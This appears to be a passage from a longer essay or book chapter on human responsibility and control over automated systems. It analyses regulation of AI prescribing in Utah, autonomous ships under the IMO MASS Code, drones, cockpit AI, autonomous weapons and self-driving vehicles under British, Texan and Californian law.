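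From the 101st patient onwards, no human decides to prescribe. The patient may have used the cream before the physician looks at the case, so by the ICO's timing rule the decision is automated, however carefully she reviews it. She can only correct the decision after it has been made. That may be enough for acne creams, where stopping treatment after a few days will often prevent serious harm, but it would not be enough for a drug that can kill with the first dose.

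One reason to review far more than 100 cases is that a faulty system could easily look perfect over so few. Suppose the software gets one prescription in 100 wrong, each patient receives one prescription and the physician catches every mistake. The chance of no mistakes among the first 100 patients is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. Over 500 patients, it falls below 1%. But if the software makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 prescriptions, there is a 61% chance that none will occur among the first 500.

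The weekly sample can find such faults later, but it protects few individual patients. If the software issues 200 prescriptions in a week and the physician checks 20 at random, she has a 10% chance of checking any particular mistake. If two of the 200 are wrong, she has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one. Over ten such weeks, the chance rises to about 88%. She will probably discover that the system has a problem, but by then most of the affected patients will have been using the wrong treatment without anyone checking it. She is now auditing the software's prescriptions and is not the author of each one.

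Nolla is then the best candidate to answer for the prescriptions. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which lasts for twelve months, the company is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. However much the physician reviews, Nolla can't use its terms of service to exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's output causes. This prevents one obvious way of leaving patients to bear the loss, but it doesn't settle who exercised medical judgement. After the 100th patient, the machine selects the treatment, Nolla answers for it, and the treatment can start before any licensed person has thought about that patient. After the 500th, a physician may never look at the case unless it falls into her weekly sample.

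Utah's earlier pilot with another company, Doctronic, relied more on a human decision. Its AI renews medicines that a licensed professional has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days, so a human once judged that the patient should have the drug. Even so, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the state a letter of concern in April, signed by 11 of its 14 members. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which pointed to safeguards: the AI must pass complex cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one themselves. The first safeguard has the same weakness as the warning in Ana's lorry, because it depends on the software recognising that a case is beyond it. The second is less vulnerable, since a pharmacist who knows the patient's other medicines may notice a danger the software missed.

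## Human command of ships, aircraft and weapons

The physician in Utah's acne pilot program has a say in fewer and fewer of the prescriptions as the program goes on. A ship's master, by contrast, is responsible for the whole ship at all times, even while she is asleep and another officer keeps watch. Regulators of ships, aircraft and weapons have mostly tried to keep a person in command as machines take over the work, but they disagree about what that person must be able to do.

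### A master who may be ashore

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted the first global rules for cargo ships that navigate by themselves or under remote control. The rules, called the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, took effect on 1 July 2026. The code is voluntary, so its provisions describe what "should" happen, and national authorities approve each ship. Such ships are still rare. One example is the Yara Birkeland, an autonomous container ship that has operated under human supervision since 2022 (Kasimatis, *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*).

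The Code's definition of "agent" covers any human or software "responsible for performing or supervising control actions". Control actions include gathering and analysing information, making decisions and carrying them out. A ship's documents should state which agent performs each automated or remote function, which agent supervises it and where each agent is. Software can therefore have an assigned role on the ship, much as Hart's captain had role-responsibility for his passengers, and it can even supervise other software. But the master should always be human.

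The master may be on board or in a remote operations centre ashore. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any time. Suppose Mara, in Rotterdam, commands a crewless ship until eight in the evening, when Jon, in Singapore, is due to take over. Jon should have time to learn the ship's condition and surroundings before he assumes responsibility. If an alarm sounds at five past eight and he is still studying the charts, Mara should still be in command. To prevent confusion, only one location should be able to control the ship at a time, and displays on the ship and ashore should show which location has control.

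This arrangement makes it clear who has to act, but an investigator may still blame somebody else afterwards. If Mara approved a route across a shoal and the ship runs aground during Jon's watch, Jon is the responsible master, but Mara may have made the worse mistake.

Jon is responsible for the ship's safe operation "at all times", including when the connection fails. The ship should then be able to enter a fallback state, a condition its designers have planned and tested, such as holding its position. By Frankfurt's test, Jon is no longer guiding the ship, because his commands cannot reach it. He can still answer for earlier decisions, such as taking the ship into crowded waters where he knew the connection was poor.

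The Code's manning rules do not specify whether one person can be master of several ships at once. They allow one centre to operate several ships, though the Code suggests that adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a new review. Without a limit, a master could be responsible for three ships but have time to attend to only one.

Under the rules, the master should be on board whenever anyone else is. This makes sense for a planned crew, but it conflicts with the rules on rescue. A crewless ship that picks up survivors should give them a way to talk to the remote centre, and this implies that the master is still ashore. The first rule probably wasn't meant to cover survivors, but it makes no exception for them.

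### Understanding, checking and overriding

Under the Code, the people responsible for operating the ship, including a remote master, should be able to understand the information the system provides, check its decisions where appropriate, and intervene or override it. They should also have "ample time and sufficient information" to assess the situation before taking control.

How much the master decides varies with the task. The navigation system should not be able to use or change a voyage plan until the master has checked and approved it. The Code has no similar requirement for avoiding collisions, so the software may turn the ship without the master's approval. This is sensible, since waiting for approval could cause the collision. The master can override a bad manoeuvre. The override should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the navigation system, so that a fault in the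 software doesn't also disable the override.

The ship's systems should also record enough for investigators to reconstruct the whole operation, including remote commands and automated decisions. The minimum storage period is only 30 days, compared with six months under the EU's AI Act. Thirty days is usually enough after a collision, because people notice it at once. But if a ship damages an undersea cable or leaks oil slowly, the records may be gone before anyone links the damage to the ship.

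### The capability gap

Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, argues that the main risk in remote command is a capability gap, in which a company names a master but doesn't equip her to command. He distinguishes four dimensions of control, each of which can fail separately:

| Dimension | What control requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
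| Epistemic | Accurate, timely and understandable information | The display shows a new course but not the vessel that the software is avoiding |
| Temporal | Enough time to understand the situation and act | The alert arrives when the ship can no longer turn away |
| Organisational | Clear lines of authority between the ship, the centre and the company | The master wants to slow down, but the centre's manager thinks the decision is his |
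| Evidentiary | Records that show what happened and whether anyone could have intervened | The log contains the master's commands but not the software's decisions |

On Leite Neves da Luz's reading, the epistemic dimension requires the master to be able to judge whether an output is reliable in the conditions for which the designers built the system. She doesn't have to follow every step of the computation. This standard is reasonable, but it assumes that she can recognise when the ship has left those conditions. Under the Code, the system itself should detect this, which has the same weakness as the warning in Ana's lorry.

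There is usually more time to act at sea than on a motorway. Two ships four nautical miles apart, approaching head-on at 12 knots each, will meet in ten minutes. But a master who has been dealing with another ship may need several of those minutes to understand the situation, and a loaded cargo ship is slow to turn or stop. The Code recommends designing watchkeeping duties to keep people attentive. Bainbridge's work suggests that this will be difficult if they are hardly ever needed.

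Leite Neves da Luz's account improves on the tracing condition for meaningful human control because it requires authority and time as well as somebody who understands the system. He presents the capability gap as a more precise problem than the responsibility gap, and it is also easier to investigate. A ship's master who had no time to act may be blameless, but an investigator can still ask who approved the arrangement that left her without it.

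The gap can also put a country in breach of its obligations. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a flag state, the country where a ship is registered, must effectively exercise jurisdiction and control over the ship, ensure that a qualified master is in charge, and require masters to help people in danger at sea. Leite Neves da Luz points out that appointing a master ashore doesn't satisfy these duties if the ship has no practical way to carry out a rescue. He wants the trials of the Code to include rescues, failing connections, competing alerts from several ships, and attempts to override the system under time pressure. He also thinks that near misses and failed interventions may reveal more than a count of voyages without accidents. He is right, because a master may complete many such voyages without ever having to show that she can intervene.

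### Can a supervised ship be autonomous?

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, finds a contradiction in this approach. Working from an advanced draft, she notes that the Code defines autonomous systems by their ability to operate without human intervention but also requires human oversight and control. She doubts that any function could be completely autonomous in practice under these rules.

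The adopted Code defines a process as autonomous if it can determine control actions without human intervention "under specified conditions", and an autonomous ship as one that can operate independently "to a varying degree". A system that can work without a human may still have one who is able to interrupt it, so a master can, without contradiction, be in control of a ship that steers itself, as Frankfurt's driver is in control of a coasting car.

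Friedman's objection is stronger as a point about practice. The Code acknowledges that operation without human interaction has limits, and concludes that operators should "always be able and prepared" to take over an autonomous function without putting the task at risk. Taken literally, this would require them to follow the ship so closely that automation would save little work. If companies read it loosely, an operator with a dozen other tasks might count as prepared. The Code doesn't say how quickly a person must be able to take over each function, and that time limit would determine how much autonomy the ship really has.

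Friedman also asks whether software could run the remote centre, so that machines on the ship would communicate only with machines ashore. The adopted text mostly rules this out, because it defines a remote operator as a qualified person and calls for enough qualified staff at a centre, though software may still share the work ashore.

### Pollution as a human act

The law of the sea defines pollution of the marine environment as something humans do. Friedman worries that if an autonomous ship discharges oil with no human intervention, the discharge might not count as pollution. States have a separate duty to prevent pollution from vessels, so different parts of the same convention could conflict. She suggests that keeping humans involved might solve the problem, though it would make the ship less autonomous.

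Oil spilled by a ship under software control probably still counts as pollution, because the convention's definition covers substances that humans introduce "directly or indirectly". People chose to send the ship out with oil on board and software in control, so they introduced the oil at least indirectly. Even on an ordinary ship, oil can escape through a corroded pipe without anyone acting at that moment. The convention also requires states to prevent pollution resulting from the use of technologies, which would make little sense if a spill didn't count as pollution when a machine was involved.

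Spying is a harder case than an oil spill. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through a country's territorial waters, but they lose it if their passage threatens that country's security. Friedman gives the example of an autonomous ship that gathers information unintentionally. The convention's list of hostile activities includes acts "aimed at" collecting information that harms the coastal state's security. A camera used to watch for other ships collects such information if it films a naval base, even if nobody aimed to collect it. The word "indirectly" makes it easy to connect the owner with an oil spill, but it doesn't establish that anyone intended to spy. The coastal state could rely on the more general rule against threatening its security, or argue that an owner who keeps and studies the film has acquired the aim afterwards.

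### Liability and the binding version

The Code does not establish who must pay or face punishment after an accident. It recommends that software be traceable to the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it, and that those organisations have ways to ensure accountability. This would help a court identify the people to question, but the Code doesn't set out how to divide the loss among them. Kasimatis lists the practical division of responsibility between the ship, the master and the remote centre among the open questions.

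One reason may be the way the IMO divides its work. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), the organisation's safety, legal and facilitation committees each began a separate review of autonomous ships in 2018, and the safety committee adopted the Code. A voluntary code can still influence liability indirectly, because authorities and companies may come to treat its recommendations as the standard of reasonable conduct. A company that gave its master no independent override would then find it harder to argue that it had taken proper care.

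IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out the timetable for a binding version. The safety committee planned to start designing the trial phase in December 2026. Work on the binding code should begin in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. These dates may move, as the target has already slipped by four years. Cain and Orford (2022), in *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code*, reported a plan for binding rules in 2028.

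### From the drone pilot to the company

The current US rules for commercial drones, known as Part 107, require a pilot or a team of observers to keep the aircraft in sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. The FAA has proposed new rules, Part 108, for routine flights out of their sight. Under the proposal, a company that showed its system meets safety standards could operate in many places without asking permission each time.

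The proposal would also move the main responsibility for following the rules from the individual pilot to the operating company, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. The people who run the flights would no longer need a traditional pilot's certificate, and the company would be responsible for training them. It would have to employ operations supervisors, who oversee overall safety, and flight coordinators, who monitor individual flights.

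The IMO's approach keeps one identifiable person responsible for each ship and tries to give that person enough control. The FAA's proposal places responsibility with the company, which already has most of the control because it chooses the aircraft, trains the staff and decides how they work. After a crash like the one in Tempe, a regulator applying rules like Part 108 would look at the company's decisions first. The coordinator could still be blamed if she had been negligent, and her employer could still dismiss her.

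A company's responsibility can also become too vague to be useful if nobody inside it has the authority to stop a dangerous flight. Requiring named roles helps, provided the supervisor can ground aircraft even when the sales department wants them to fly. A good test would be to ask who can cancel a day's deliveries and whether that person has ever done so.

The coordinator may also be unaware of nearby aircraft, because some don't broadcast their position. The proposal would require drones to detect these aircraft by their own means only in the busier classes of controlled airspace around airports and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, a coordinator's screen might show no other aircraft while a small aeroplane approaches the drone, and no amount of training could make up for the missing information. CSIS criticises the proposal because the number of people on the ground is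 a poor guide to the number of aircraft above them. It recommends independent detection wherever there is a real risk of meeting such aircraft.

Companies would also depend on outside services for data about the airspace. A related proposal, Part 146, would put the providers of these automated services under FAA oversight. If a provider's error led two drones to collide, the FAA could question the provider as well as the companies that relied on it.

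None of this is law yet. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the FAA sent its final version for White House review on 10 July 2026 without making the content public. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the rule was still under review. The published version may differ from the proposal, including in how it divides responsibility.

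### Cooperation and collaboration in the cockpit

Most pilots of passenger aircraft will work alongside AI systems long before such systems replace them. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency sorts AI systems into three levels. Level 1 systems assist a human, Level 2 systems work with a human as a team, and Level 3 systems decide and act largely by themselves. The agency divides Level 2 into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B).

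In cooperation, the system helps achieve the human's goal. The division of tasks is fixed in advance, and the system reports what it is doing. The human and the system don't need a shared understanding of the situation, and the human keeps full authority. In collaboration, they work towards a shared goal and solve problems together. They need a shared understanding of the situation and can change their strategy and division of tasks as they go, so communication is essential. The human has only partial authority.

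Suppose a passenger falls ill and the pilot decides to divert. A cooperating system might find the nearest suitable airport and fly there when she tells it to. A collaborating system might suggest a more distant airport with a better hospital, learn from her that the passenger can't wait, revise the plan and offer to handle the radio while she talks to the cabin crew. Ana's lorry would at most cooperate with her, because it can't discuss a plan.

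Collaboration in this sense comes close to meeting Bratman's conditions for acting together, but not Gilbert's, since the system owes the pilot nothing.

The distinction between cooperating and collaborating systems matters for command because international aviation rules give the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft. If a system can take over tasks during the flight, she may have final authority in law but only partial authority over what happens from minute to minute. The two can be compatible, since a captain also lets a co-pilot fly and can take back control, but she has to know which tasks the system has taken on. A cooperating system makes this easier because the division of tasks doesn't change. A collaborating system could help more in an emergency but could also leave the pilot unsure who is doing what, so its designers have more to prove.

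### Judgment or control over weapons

Governments disagree even about what to call the human's role in controlling weapons. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention. The 2023 version requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many other governments and campaigners prefer the term "meaningful human control".

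A person can have either judgment or control over a weapon without the other. A commander who studies the target area and the weapon's test results before launching it has exercised judgment, even if nobody can call the weapon back. An operator who has a working abort switch but can't tell what the weapon is aiming at has some control but little basis for judgment. The US government told a UN expert group in 2018 that human judgment over the use of force doesn't require manual control of the weapon, and that the appropriate level of judgment depends on the circumstances.

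This flexibility is the directive's main attraction and its main weakness. A system that shoots down incoming missiles has to act faster than a person can approve each shot, so one level of supervision wouldn't suit every weapon. But outsiders can't tell from the word "appropriate" when a government has fallen short. The directive also has more specific requirements. A weapon should keep to limits of time and place that fit the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it should stop or request further input from the operator. The first requirement is the kind of advance control that Wood defends. The second works only if the weapon can detect that it is about to exceed its limits.

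The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, also wants limits on where and for how long an autonomous weapon can operate. Its 2021 position adds that people must supervise the weapon effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate it in time. The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, and any use of autonomous weapons against people. In practice, then, it and Washington are closer on limits set in advance than their slogans suggest, but they disagree more about supervision after launch and outright bans. A commander's careful judgment at launch might satisfy Sparrow's demand that somebody be responsible for the deaths. It would not help a soldier who surrendered ten minutes later, but a supervisor who could see him and stop the weapon might.

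The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. The chair of the expert group has tried to combine the two vocabularies, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes the chair's background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group also provisionally agreed on a description of the weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. As with autonomous ships, this describes what the system can do, so a rule can require human control over the system without contradicting the description.

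In September 2026 the group agreed on a set of elements for an international instrument. The chair of a later UN meeting praised the group for reaching consensus without deciding the instrument's legal form. The convention's review conference in November then had to decide whether to begin negotiating a binding treaty. On 18 November, during the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act and called for preserving meaningful human control over the use of force. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 of the convention's 128 members as in favour of binding rules or open to negotiating them.

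The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Supporters of a treaty replied that the people who wrote those laws didn't have automated targeting in mind. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording became weaker overnight. At about two in the morning, a proposal was made to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

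The expert group now has two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss president of the conference defended this as a significant step forward. It is at least a small one, because the previous mandate asked the group only to formulate elements of an instrument (UNODA, 2025), whereas the new one asks for the instrument itself. But any member can still block a binding protocol in 2028. Until states agree on one, the directive's standard applies only to the United States, and no treaty defines or requires meaningful human control. Løvold concludes that governments that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention, where Russia and the United States could not veto the text but could decline to sign it.

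## Who drives a car that drives itself

When a lorry with nobody at the wheel runs a red light, police need to know who broke the law and where to send the ticket. Most traffic laws apply to the driver, so legislators have to decide whether a person in the vehicle still counts as the driver, whether a company does, or whether the machine itself can break the rules. Britain, Texas and California have given different answers, each of which implies a definition of driving.

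### Control and monitoring in British law

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorise vehicles that can travel "autonomously", safely and legally in specified places and conditions. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment, rather than an individual, controls it, and if no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving.

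"Control" here means only control of the vehicle's motion, so choosing the destination or deciding to set off in fog doesn't count. Frankfurt's coasting driver, who guides the car just by being ready to brake, doesn't control it in this sense either. The Act's second condition covers her readiness. While she watches the road in order to step in, the car isn't travelling autonomously, even though it may be controlling itself.

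The vehicle's equipment includes its software and any electronic equipment elsewhere that interacts with it. If Ana's lorry relied on a server in another country, the server would count as part of the lorry. This removes one of the obstacles Chai and Railton identified to penalising an AI agent, that its program may run partly in the cloud. A lorry steered remotely by a person is not autonomous, because an individual is still controlling it.

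The emphasis on monitoring comes from a four-year review by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, summarised in *Automated Vehicles* (2022). Respondents wanted a clear line between systems that need a person's attention and systems that don't. They pointed to the "problem of passivity", which is that people find it harder to watch a task than to do it. The commissions concluded that the law should not hold people accountable for failing to notice problems once their eyes and minds have wandered from the road.

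The commissions therefore rejected several compromises. SAE's standard suggests that a person who needn't watch the road should still respond to an evident failure such as a burst tyre. German law requires a response to "obvious circumstances", and French law requires one to emergency vehicles. The commissions thought this was too much to expect of someone who had been told not to pay attention. Even attentive drivers often can't regain control of a car after a tyre bursts, and a deaf person or someone playing loud music may not hear a siren. In their view, a vehicle isn't self-driving if its safety depends on a person noticing such things unprompted.

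This makes the human's position clearer but requires more of the software. The commissions expected that early systems would be unable to handle some fairly common events, such as floods, and wanted the vehicle to detect when it couldn't cope and either ask for help or stop safely. Ana's lorry would fail that requirement, because it didn't detect a problem until two seconds before the crash.

### The user-in-charge

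When an authorised system is driving, the person at the wheel may become what the Act calls the "user-in-charge", someone who is in the vehicle and in position to control it but is not controlling it. The term applies only when the system is authorised for use with a user-in-charge. Other systems can drive with nobody at the wheel, and a licensed company must then oversee the journey.

The user-in-charge commits no offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven", so she is not guilty of a driving offence if the lorry speeds, runs a red light or kills somebody by driving dangerously. But the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) say she must be qualified and fit to drive, stay awake and remain in the driving seat. She is still responsible for insurance, securing the load and children's seat belts, and she may not use a mobile phone.

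To keep these duties in place, the Act deems her to be the driver for the purposes of any law, even though under another rule she isn't controlling the vehicle. Many of a driver's duties have nothing to do with steering, and they would lapse whenever the system was on if nobody were the driver. The Act adds that she has not brought about the vehicle's behaviour unless she really has. If she leaves a child unbuckled, she is as guilty as any other driver. If the lorry speeds while she sits still, the law treats her as a driver who did not cause the speeding.

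By Feinberg's accordion effect, the lorry's speeding could count as something Ana did, because she switched the system on. The Act prevents prosecutors from treating the speeding as hers on that basis. But a user-in-charge does commit an offence by switching the system on if it would have been obvious to a careful and competent user, at that moment, that the vehicle's condition made it dangerous to use in that way. A driver who switched the system on with a sensor hanging off its mount could be guilty, and if somebody died as a result she could face life imprisonment.

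Climbing into the back wouldn't free her of the driver's remaining duties, either. She would no longer be the user-in-charge, because she couldn't take control from there, but the law would still treat her as the driver until somebody replaced her or the system was off.

### Transition demands

A vehicle may ask the user-in-charge to take over, which the Act calls a transition demand. The government must set requirements designed to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that this happens in four steps:

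1. The vehicle issues a demand that anyone who could legally be in the seat can perceive, including people with disabilities.
2. It continues to drive safely and legally for a transition period, which is long enough for the person to get ready and take control.
3. It alerts her again when the period ends.
4. If she still hasn't taken over, it deals with the situation safely.

The Act doesn't set the length of the period. The commissions found no clear evidence of how long people need, but reported that ten seconds may be adequate. Ana's lorry covers about 222 metres in ten seconds at 80 kilometres an hour, so it would have to detect a problem at that distance or be able to stop without her. For the fourth step, the commissions expected at least a controlled stop in the lane.

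The user-in-charge keeps her immunity until the transition period ends, so she has the whole period to respond. Even afterwards, she remains immune if the offence results from the vehicle's failure to deal safely with her inaction. She can still be liable for some offences if she ignores a demand. Suppose the lorry gives Ana ten seconds' notice, she does nothing, and it stops safely in its lane. If she then leaves it blocking the motorway when she could easily drive it away, she may be guilty of an offence, because she had a driver's duties again and could fulfil them.

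The Act also protects a person who takes over too late to prevent a crash. If Ana grabs the wheel one second before impact, she is controlling the lorry and is no longer the user-in-charge. She still has a defence if the crash results from what the lorry did before she took over and she then drove as well as a careful and competent driver would have. Without this rule, she could be guilty because the system returned control when nobody could have prevented the crash, and people who kept their hands off the wheel would be safer from prosecution than people who tried to help.

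To use the immunity in court, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that no transition period had expired. The best evidence will often be the vehicle's records, which the manufacturer may hold. Without them, she may be unable to prove either point. The Act allows the government to require companies to collect and share information, so her access to the records will depend largely on how the government uses that power.

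### How a vehicle breaks the law

A vehicle "commits a traffic infraction" under the Act if, while its system is driving, it does something that would have been an offence, or incurred a penalty charge, had an individual been in control. We must assume that "nothing can be proved about the mental state" of this imagined individual. A vehicle can therefore commit an infraction by speeding, which needs no guilty state of mind, but not one that depends on proof of intention or knowledge.

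This avoids the dispute about whether machines have intentions, since a regulator can decide whether a lorry committed an infraction without asking how its software represented the road. But a lorry that misread a car and a lorry that drove on after its software registered the car may have committed the same infraction, although the second suggests a much worse design. The regulator would have to consider that difference when choosing a response.

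The vehicle can't pay a fine, so the Act requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity". The commissions describe the entity as the manufacturer or developer that puts the vehicle forward and takes responsibility for its actions. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation after an infraction, and it can fine a company that breaks the regulatory requirements. Because one authorisation can cover every vehicle of a type, a single infraction could in principle take a whole fleet off the road, whereas a person's loss of a licence removes only one driver.

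The Act uses two standards. Before authorising a vehicle, the government asks whether its overall risk of committing infractions is acceptably low. After an incident, it asks whether the vehicle committed an infraction on that occasion. Even a good system will therefore sometimes commit infractions, much as Himmelreich's commander can choose an acceptable risk and still have to answer for a death. An infraction gives the regulator a reason to investigate, but doesn't show that authorising the vehicle was a mistake.

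Where police officers could order a driver to stop, they may also send the order to the vehicle's equipment. For the purpose of infractions, this counts as an order to a driver. A vehicle with a user-in-charge can comply by immediately issuing a transition demand and passing the order on to that person.

### What is in force

Nobody in Britain can use the immunity yet. The official text of the Act, updated to 12 June 2026, marks the new police powers and the rules on authorisation, infractions and the user-in-charge as not in force. Two smaller changes took effect on 1 January 2026, extending the offences of tampering with vehicles and fitting dangerous parts to cover software.

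*Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that most of the rules on permits for automated taxis and buses came into force on 15 May 2026. The government can't authorise any vehicle under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, and it was consulting on a draft until 9 September. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" to market a vehicle to the British public unless the vehicle is officially listed or authorised as able to drive itself. They may still use the term "autonomous emergency braking" if they don't suggest that the whole car drives itself.

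The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted in October that no fully driverless passenger service had yet started in Europe. Wolmar's *London is the big test for driverless cars* (2026) reported that a couple of dozen test vehicles were on London's streets, with safety drivers ready to take over. Wolmar overtook one that was stuck in a one-way street, apparently unable to determine whether a car being parked was in its way. The safety drivers in these vehicles have the same job as Ana, but without the immunity she might have.

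### Texas and California

A 2017 Texas law treated the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator, but only for judging compliance with traffic laws. The owner didn't have to be in the vehicle. The law also treated the system as licensed to drive. In 2025 the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* replaced both provisions. The system itself now "is the operator" whenever it is engaged, and neither it nor anyone in the vehicle needs a licence while the system is driving.

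Under a separate rule, the ticket for an automated vehicle goes to its owner, or to the company that holds the state's authorisation if the vehicle operates under one. Companies need this authorisation to carry goods or passengers commercially without a human driver. Texas thus attributes the driving to the machine and then holds the owner or company responsible for it, two steps that the 2017 law combined.

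The two steps cover different vehicles. The first applies to any vehicle with an automated driving system, which includes SAE's Level 3. The rule about tickets covers only an "automated motor vehicle", which the statute defines as one capable of Level 4 or 5. So when a Level 3 system runs a red light, the system is the operator, but the rule doesn't specify who gets the ticket. The 2017 definition excluded systems that rely on a person to respond to failures. The amendment brought in Level 3 by deleting that restriction, but it didn't extend the ticket rule to Level 3.

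Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to send a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when they see an apparent traffic violation. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles explains the procedure in a memo, *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). An officer can speak to the vehicle's remote operator and leave the notice with the vehicle's registration papers. The manufacturer risks its permit if it doesn't pass the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer judged the driving dangerous and asked for priority review.

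The memo gets the information to a regulator without specifying who was driving, and that is enough to reveal whether a company's vehicles keep making the same mistake. But passing on a notice is not a punishment, and under the memo a manufacturer puts its permit at risk only if it fails to report.

### The UN driving rules

In June 2026 a UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that a system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The British Act similarly requires safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Both standards are stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk or while texting.

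The rules require manufacturers to manage safety throughout the system's life and show that it poses no unreasonable risk. They must test it in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the proposal, under which manufacturers would also set out their evidence in a safety case, a documented argument that the system can safely do all of the driving. After the vehicles go on sale, manufacturers must monitor them and report on their performance, and the vehicles must record safety data. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so that they could apply to vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

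These rules set out what a vehicle must be able to do. They require the manufacturer to prove safety but leave each country to decide who is legally the driver. They also use the imagined competent driver differently from the British definition of an infraction, which depends on whether a person in control of a particular vehicle at a particular moment would have broken the law. The safety standards compare the system's driving in general with that of good human drivers, so a system could do better than they do overall and still occasionally hit a stationary car that any of them would have seen.

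### Ana's crash under three sets of rules

Who the driver is depends on whether the manufacturer designed Ana's lorry for continual supervision, which we have left open until now. For the British and Californian rules, we assume that the manufacturer has the necessary authorisation or permit if the design lets Ana look away.

| | The design requires Ana to watch the road | The design lets Ana look away |
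|---|---|---|
| Britain, once the Act is fully in force | Ana is the driver, with no immunity | Ana is the user-in-charge, and the manufacturer answers to the regulator for any infraction |
| Texas | Ana is the driver | The system is the operator; the owner or authorisation holder gets the ticket at Level 4, but the ticket rule names nobody at Level 3 |
| California | Ana is the driver | The manufacturer may receive a notice, which leaves open whether Ana was the driver |

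If Ana was on her phone and could have seen the car in time, her liability for the same conduct and the same death depends on her legal role. As an ordinary driver in Britain, she might face prison for causing death by dangerous driving, whereas a user-in-charge could be guilty of using the phone but not of causing the death.

If she was the user-in-charge, she would not lose the immunity because of the warning either. Two seconds is less than the average driver needs to take over, so it could hardly count as the adequate transition period required, and the lorry did not drive safely in that time. If a van had hidden the car from her, she would probably be innocent even if she was the driver, because a careful and competent driver could not have avoided the crash from where she sat.

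The van makes it harder to say whether the lorry committed an infraction. The test under the Act is only what would follow if an individual were in control, and the Act doesn't specify what that individual can see. Suppose the lorry's radar could detect the stationary car when a human eye could not. If the imagined driver sees only what Ana saw, she was not careless, and there may have been no infraction. If she also has the radar's information, she should have braked. Regulators will probably have to settle this, since a rule that ignored the radar would excuse a vehicle for failing to use sensors that were supposed to make it safer than a person.

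So far the duty to watch has come from the design, but in our original case the haulage company also ordered Ana to watch. Even if the lorry didn't need her supervision, British law would not count it as travelling "autonomously" while she was watching in order to step in. She would still be the user-in-charge, because that definition depends only on control, not on monitoring. The company could dismiss her for looking at her phone, but its order could not make her guilty of an offence because of how the lorry drove.

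In Texas, the same order could affect whether the company needs state authorisation. A Level 4 lorry needs it to carry goods without a human driver, and the statute defines a human driver as a person in the vehicle who "controls all or part" of the driving task, which includes monitoring the road. A company could argue that by ordering Ana to watch, it had put a human driver on board and needed no authorisation. The argument is weak, because watching is not controlling and the system monitors the road itself. If it succeeded, a company could avoid regulation by hiring someone to watch the road.

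The line between the table's two columns is clear, as the commissions wanted, but their reason for drawing it applies to both columns, because people find it no easier to watch a system that requires watching than one that doesn't. If it is unfair to blame a user-in-charge whose mind wandered, it is not obvious why the driver of a supervised lorry should bear the full blame for the same lapse. The best defence is that somebody has to catch the errors of a system that isn't safe alone, and a driver with immunity would have less reason to try. That justifies giving the duty to drivers in the first column, where the Tempe operator would have been, but it doesn't justify treating every failure as theirs.

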